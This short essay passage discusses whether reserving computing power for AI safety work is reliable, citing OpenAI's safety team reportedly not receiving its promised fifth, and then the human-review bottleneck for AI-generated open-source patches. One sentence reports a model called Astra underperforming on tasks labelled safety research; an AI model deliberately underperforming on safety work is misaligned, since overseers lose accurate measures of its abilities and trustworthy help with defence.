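A promise to reserve computing power for defence may not be kept. OpenAI's safety team reportedly never received the fifth of the company's computing power that it had been promised. A model may also underperform on defensive work, as Astra did on tasks labelled safety research. Even if a fifth were reserved, the other four-fifths could still be used to speed up capabilities, so the reserve would not slow a race.

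Even if AI did more of the work, patches would still have to wait for people to review them. In its open-source work, OpenAI had found 858 issues and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. More AI labour could turn many of the remaining issues into tested patches. It would do much less to help maintainers review those patches, and paying them a salary might help more.
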